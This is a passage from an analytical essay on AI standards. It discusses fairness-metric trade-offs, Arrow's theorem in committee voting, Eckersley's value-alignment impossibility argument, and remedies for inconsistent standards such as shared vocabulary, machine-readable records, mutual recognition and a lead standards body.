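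Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the groups' base rates are close to equal. In the loan example, suppose a standard lets each measure differ between the groups by up to 10 percentage points. A model with precision of 82 and 72 per cent, miss rates of 25 and 15 per cent, and false positive rates of about 16 and 8 per cent would comply. A tolerance can thus make an impossible requirement feasible, but a standards committee has to decide how large it should be.

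### How ISO/IEC TR 24027 handles the choice

The ISO/IEC technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021) leaves this choice to the people who develop and use the system. It leaves fairness undefined because views of it vary between cultures, generations and political opinions. It accepts that a system cannot always satisfy all its stakeholders. In its example, a university's admissions office wants scholarships spread fairly across regions, while a professor wants one for a particular student.

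The report describes four main measures of fairness. Equalised odds requires groups to have equal miss rates and equal false positive rates. Equality of opportunity requires only equal miss rates, and predictive equality only equal false positive rates. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. The report suggests elsewhere that testers also compare precision between groups, but it does not include equal precision among the four. Before testing, developers can decide which groups to compare, choose and justify their measures, and set an allowable difference, which the report calls "delta".

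The report does not set the delta, so banks that follow it can disagree about whether the original loan model is fair. A bank that chose equalised odds would count the model as fair with a delta of 15 points but not with a delta of 10. A bank could also follow the report by choosing equality of opportunity, and it would then count the model as fair with any delta, because the miss rates are identical.

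There are good reasons not to prescribe one measure for every system. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) suggests that equally accurate predictions for each group may suit advertising, where overall accuracy is the main aim. In medicine, giving each group the same share of treatment would be wrong if one group is at greater risk of the disease. A single-sector standard could therefore prescribe a measure more sensibly than TR 24027 could.

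The European draft on bias, prEN 18283, also appears to leave providers some choice. According to DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the draft's scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification". If a provider's specification mentions only sex, it is unclear how far the standard would require the provider to look for age bias.

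### Voting on the measure

A committee that has to give up one measure might put the matter to a vote. Suppose three members rank equal precision, equal miss rates and equal false positive rates as follows:

| Member | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Precision | Miss rate | False positive rate |
| Regulator | Miss rate | False positive rate | Precision |
| Consumer group | False positive rate | Precision | Miss rate |

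Two of the three committee members prefer precision to miss rate, two prefer miss rate to false positive rate, and two prefer false positive rate to precision. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever measure the committee adopts, two members would prefer another. The result also depends on the order of voting. If the committee first compares precision with miss rate and then compares the winner with false positive rate, false positive rate wins. If it first compares miss rate with false positive rate and then compares the winner with precision, precision wins.

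The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is not just a weakness of majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states five conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

- it works for any combination of rankings that people might have;
- it always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking;
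- no single person's preferences always prevail;
- the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

No procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Arrow called these conditions "value judgments", not truths of logic, and each way around his theorem either drops one of them or uses more information than rankings contain.

The procedure often doesn't need to handle every combination of rankings. If the options lie on a scale and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people produces no circles, and the middle favourite wins. Suppose a trade union wants a hiring filter to wrongly reject at most 1 per cent of qualified applicants, a regulator wants 3 per cent and an employer wants 5 per cent. The 3 per cent limit beats each alternative by two votes to one. A committee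 may therefore find it easier to vote on a numerical limit than on which measure to limit, because the measures have no natural order.

A points system drops the condition that only the two options under comparison matter. In the Borda count, each member gives three points to their first choice of three options, two to their second and one to their last. This resolves many circles but not the one above, in which all the measures tie at six points. A member can also help a favourite by dishonestly ranking its closest rival last.

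Members could instead grade each option as good, acceptable or poor, and the committee could rank the options by their median grades. Grades contain information that rankings leave out, such as whether a member's last choice is still acceptable. With an odd number of voters, median grading meets Arrow's conditions once they are reworded for grades. A committee could also compare how strongly people are affected, such as by weighing a rejected applicant's loss against the bank's. Arrow considered such comparisons between people meaningless, but many economists and philosophers do not.

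Formal ISO ballots largely avoid voting cycles because countries accept or reject a single draft. The working group that writes the draft chooses between the several measures before the vote, which is another reason to care about who sits in that group.

### When the values themselves conflict

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) thinks Arrow's theorem may matter less for AI, because AI systems need not accept its limits on comparing people's preferences. Eckersley instead argues from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Conflicts arise there even within a single person's values.

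The argument uses a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. In this invented illustration, 100 means a very good life and 1 a life barely worth living.

1. Start with 1,000 people who are all at 100.
2. Raise them to 101 and add a million people at 1. Everyone already there is better off and the new lives are worth living, so the outcome seems no worse.
3. Put everyone at 2 instead. If the added group is large enough, many people accept that this equal outcome is at least as good as the unequal one.
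4. Raise everyone to 3, which is clearly better.

Together, these steps imply that a population of 1,001,000 people at 3 is better off than one of 1,000 people at 100. Many people reject that conclusion. They think at least one population of very good lives is no worse than any population of lives barely worth living, however large. Each of these judgments is plausible, but no complete and consistent ranking of outcomes can satisfy all of them.

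Eckersley concludes that systems making important decisions about people's lives, such as software that allocates doctors' time or laboratory tests, should not have an objective that ranks every possible outcome. Eckersley mostly rejects several alternatives. Learning values from people does not help if the result is still a complete ranking, and adopting one of the unwelcome conclusions would be irresponsible while people disagree so much. A fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare can stop making sense when the population grows.

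Eckersley favours letting a system treat some outcomes as not comparable, or assign only a probability that one is better than another. This removes the contradiction, but Eckersley proves that at least two judgments must be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would still imply an answer to it. The system also needs a rule for what to do when it cannot rank its options, such as doing nothing or asking a person.

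The theorem has little direct bearing on most AI standards because the systems they cover, such as hiring filters, do not affect how many people exist. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other aims, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and cites the fairness results as early examples, but does not prove this generally. The proposed solution is still useful to a standards committee. A standard could require a provider to identify the cases that its criteria cannot rank and send them to a named person, instead of forcing every trade-off into one score.

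### The level of risk and the authority to set it

Consistent axioms do not determine how much risk is acceptable. Similarly, the axioms for coherent risk measures left banking regulators to choose the confidence level. A committee can add a risk limit as another axiom, but it must still choose that limit itself.

It could instead try to derive the level from costs. Eckersley notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency puts a value on a statistical life, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If a safeguard costs $8 million and would prevent one death on average, an agency that values a life at $10 million would require it, but one that uses $5 million would not. The agencies would then be disagreeing about the value of a life instead of the acceptable risk.

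Even if everyone agreed on the limit, the question of who has the authority to set it would remain. One consistent set of axioms can include "the regulator sets the limit", and another can include "the provider sets the limit". But including the first statement does not give the regulator any power. That power has to come from a law, a contract or people's willingness to accept its decisions.

Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, describe this difficulty under the AI Act. The Act requires providers to look for certain biases and reduce them, but leaves much of the detail to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. Those bodies can settle the value questions themselves, but critics say they have no legitimacy to do so. They can instead seek agreement among groups, but the groups' interests may be too far apart. Davis and Schmidt add that the European documents on bias available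 in 2025 avoided the question. More mathematics would not resolve the critics' objection that these bodies lack legitimacy.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that researchers and civil society assess how severe society-wide harms are, governments set the acceptable levels, and developers keep their models within them. Under the company safety frameworks described earlier, developers largely set the acceptable level themselves. Both arrangements are logically consistent, and the case for preferring governments is that they are accountable to the public.

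### What axioms can still do

Supporters of axioms can reply that they never meant to replace political decisions. Axioms make those decisions visible and rule out demands that no one could meet. The fairness results support this reply. Before the proofs, a committee might have written all three equalities into a standard and blamed developers when none complied. Now it knows it must say which mistake matters more. Once it does, the public can object to a specific choice, such as rejecting more reliable young borrowers, instead of to a vague promise of fairness.

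This is a real benefit, and it does not require a complete foundation for AI safety, since Chouldechova needed only one equation. But a formal statement would keep a committee from agreeing on something vague, and a committee forced to choose between equal miss rates and equal false positive rates might produce no standard at all. Whether having no standard is worse than having a vague one depends on the subject. A vague standard for a bank's credit model may at least get people to test for bias, while a vague limit on dangerous failures may give buyers confidence that the evidence does not support.

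### Why one project abandoned a universal taxonomy

Raman and colleagues first tried to fix the inconsistent classification of AI harms by compiling existing taxonomies and drawing on other risk databases, including an early version of the MIT repository. As they worked, they came to think that the differences between taxonomies were not necessarily a defect. They gave up on a universal taxonomy and instead chose a set of principles for setting thresholds and eight risk categories, including cyberattacks, deception and discrimination.

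Their main reason was that the same fault can pose different risks to different parties. When a model makes things up, its developer may worry about the product's reputation. A company that builds on the model may worry that it cannot correct the problem without knowing the training data. A user may come to rely on false answers, and a news organisation may fear that the public will stop trusting information in general. They therefore want any common taxonomy to reflect national, cultural and organisational attitudes to risk as well as the research literature.

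The example is a good argument against a taxonomy that assigns each fault to a single category, but a weaker one against a common taxonomy, because one list could record the four effects separately. The MIT team fitted most of the risk categories it collected into one scheme. The Berkeley researchers acknowledge that a standard taxonomy would make assessments easier to compare, and they recommend mapping taxonomies to each other and standardising them where feasible. Their decision suggests that agreeing on one classification takes more effort than it is worth when the immediate task is to set limits.

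They also want thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Such thresholds can still reflect different attitudes to risk. For example, two countries can set different limits on AI help with biological weapons but agree on how to measure it.

### Shared vocabulary

A shared vocabulary is the most modest alternative to axioms. Committees agree on what words mean, or at least label the different meanings, without changing the requirements. ISO/IEC TR 5469 already labels its two definitions of risk.

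The word "bias" shows how much labelling can help. TR 24027 defines it as a systematic difference in treatment, which can be good, bad or neutral, and states that classification systems cannot work without it. The AI Act requires providers to reduce certain biases. A reader who assumed the same meaning in both might think that the Act prohibits classification. A university that prefers qualified job applicants is biased in TR 24027's sense, even though it may be fair. It could remove that bias by rejecting every applicant, but this may be unfair. Using two labels, such as "difference in treatment" and "unfair discrimination", would remove the confusion without changing any requirement.

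After the three committee members agree on what precision and miss rate mean, they still want different measures, so shared definitions cannot settle their remaining disagreement.

### Machine-readable records

A more ambitious proposal is to standardise the evidence. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for "ISO-like" interoperability protocols, under which each AI system would come with a structured, machine-readable file. The file would record the system's purpose, training data, energy use, known limitations, test results and legal category. One of their examples is a hospital triage system whose file includes two fairness scores and a warning that nobody has validated the system for children. A regulator's software could read the warning and block the system's use in a children's ward.

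The protocol would not change legal limits. If one country focuses on equal miss rates and another on demographic parity, the file would define each measure and list the groups compared, the result and the legal threshold. Each regulator would then apply its own rule to the same file. Wasi and colleagues present this as a way to cut repeated paperwork, especially for small firms.

The format's proposed minimum is one overall fairness measure and one that compares groups, both chosen by the developer. Two banks could therefore report different measures, which a customer could not compare. For yes-or-no decisions, a better minimum would be four counts for each group. In the loan example, the younger group has 400 defaulters flagged, 100 defaulters missed, 100 reliable applicants flagged and 400 reliable applicants accepted. The older group's counts, in the same order, are 160, 40, 40 and 760.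 Anyone could calculate all the measures discussed above from these eight numbers.

Wasi and colleagues argue that the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 helped companies put the EU's general data protection law into practice. They admit that this precedent is limited, because ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation works, whereas their files would describe how a product behaves. A closer precedent is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. If a component has a security flaw, customers can search the list to see whether their software is affected. The practice spread without an international treaty, after an American executive order and government purchasing rules required it.

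However, a list of components is easier to check than a test result, because a program either contains a component or it doesn't, while a miss rate depends on whom the developer tested and how. Wasi and colleagues propose digital signatures, which prove that nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it. A signature doesn't prove that the numbers in the file were true, so they also want independent auditors to repeat tests on the same data. Even then, a bank may not know how many rejected applicants would have repaid a loan, because it never gave them one.

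### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's rules or checks without adopting them. The best-known precedent is the 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 per cent alcohol, but a French blackcurrant liqueur contained less than 20 per cent. The court ruled that Germany could not ban a drink lawfully made and sold in France, since buyers could read its strength on the label. Countries could still enforce stricter rules where necessary, for instance to protect public health.

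The judgment resolved a difference in strictness without requiring agreement on the right strength for liqueur. This approach is harder to apply to AI because the people at risk are often not the buyers. A label on a hiring filter informs the employer but does not protect an applicant whom the filter wrongly rejects. If one country allows 3 per cent wrongful rejections and another allows 1 per cent, full recognition would also give suppliers a reason to seek approval in the more lenient country.

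Countries can instead recognise only each other's tests. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, approved laboratories on each side can test telecommunications equipment against the other side's rules. For the hiring filter, a laboratory in one country could measure a wrongful rejection rate of 2.5 per cent, and the other country would accept the figure but still refuse the product under its 1 per cent limit. The supplier would save the cost of a second test. This works only if both countries count wrongful rejections in the same way, so they would first need a shared vocabulary and test method.

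### One lead body

Governments could also put one organisation in charge. ISO and IEC set a precedent in 1987, when they merged their overlapping information technology committees into JTC 1, the parent of today's international AI committee. The merger is a large part of why ISO and IEC do not publish rival AI standards, but it did not stop IEEE, ITU or the European committee from writing their own.

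Wasi and colleagues suggest that ISO lead the work on their protocol together with IEEE, NIST and the OECD. A lead body could keep a list of projects, assign subjects that no project covers, and ask a committee to stop work on a subject that another has already covered. It could also require every document to use the same terms.

Giving a lead body the final say over content would be riskier. One mistaken definition would spread everywhere, and groups with no seat, such as European consumer organisations if ISO were in charge, would have no other body to turn to. The EU would probably reject any text it considered incompatible with the AI Act. A single body doesn't guarantee consistency either, as JTC 21's two definitions of harm show.

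### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Duplication | Difference of meaning | Difference of strictness | Contradiction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms | Can show that two requirements are equivalent | Strong where experts can define the terms formally | Trace it to a specific choice, but do not make the choice | Detect it, but do not decide which rule gives way | Reveal unanswered questions |
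| Shared vocabulary | Little effect | Strong | No effect | Removes those that are only apparent | Little effect |
| Machine-readable records | Strong, if regulators accept the same file | Make different definitions visible | Make different limits visible | Little effect | Reveal missing evidence |
| Mutual recognition | Strong for repeated tests and approvals | No effect, and needs shared terms to work well | Full recognition lets products cross borders despite it | Can remove it, if following one set of rules is enough | No effect |
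| One lead body | Strong, if other bodies stop competing | Strong within its own documents | Can set one limit, if its members agree | Can amend or withdraw one of the rules | Can assign the missing work |

Some of these effects depend on who made the rules. If two voluntary standards conflicted on how long to keep logs, a lead body could amend one of them. Only a legislature, a court or an agreement between governments could resolve a conflict between two laws, and a program that found the conflict would mainly help locate the provisions involved.

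The remedies also differ in how much cooperation they need before anyone benefits. If two committees label their definitions of risk at their next revision, readers of both standards benefit. A record format becomes useful once one large buyer demands it, as the American government did for software components. Mutual recognition requires two governments to trust each other's laboratories. A lead body has the widest potential effect in the table but is the hardest to establish, because most of its rivals must give up work that brings them members, income and influence.
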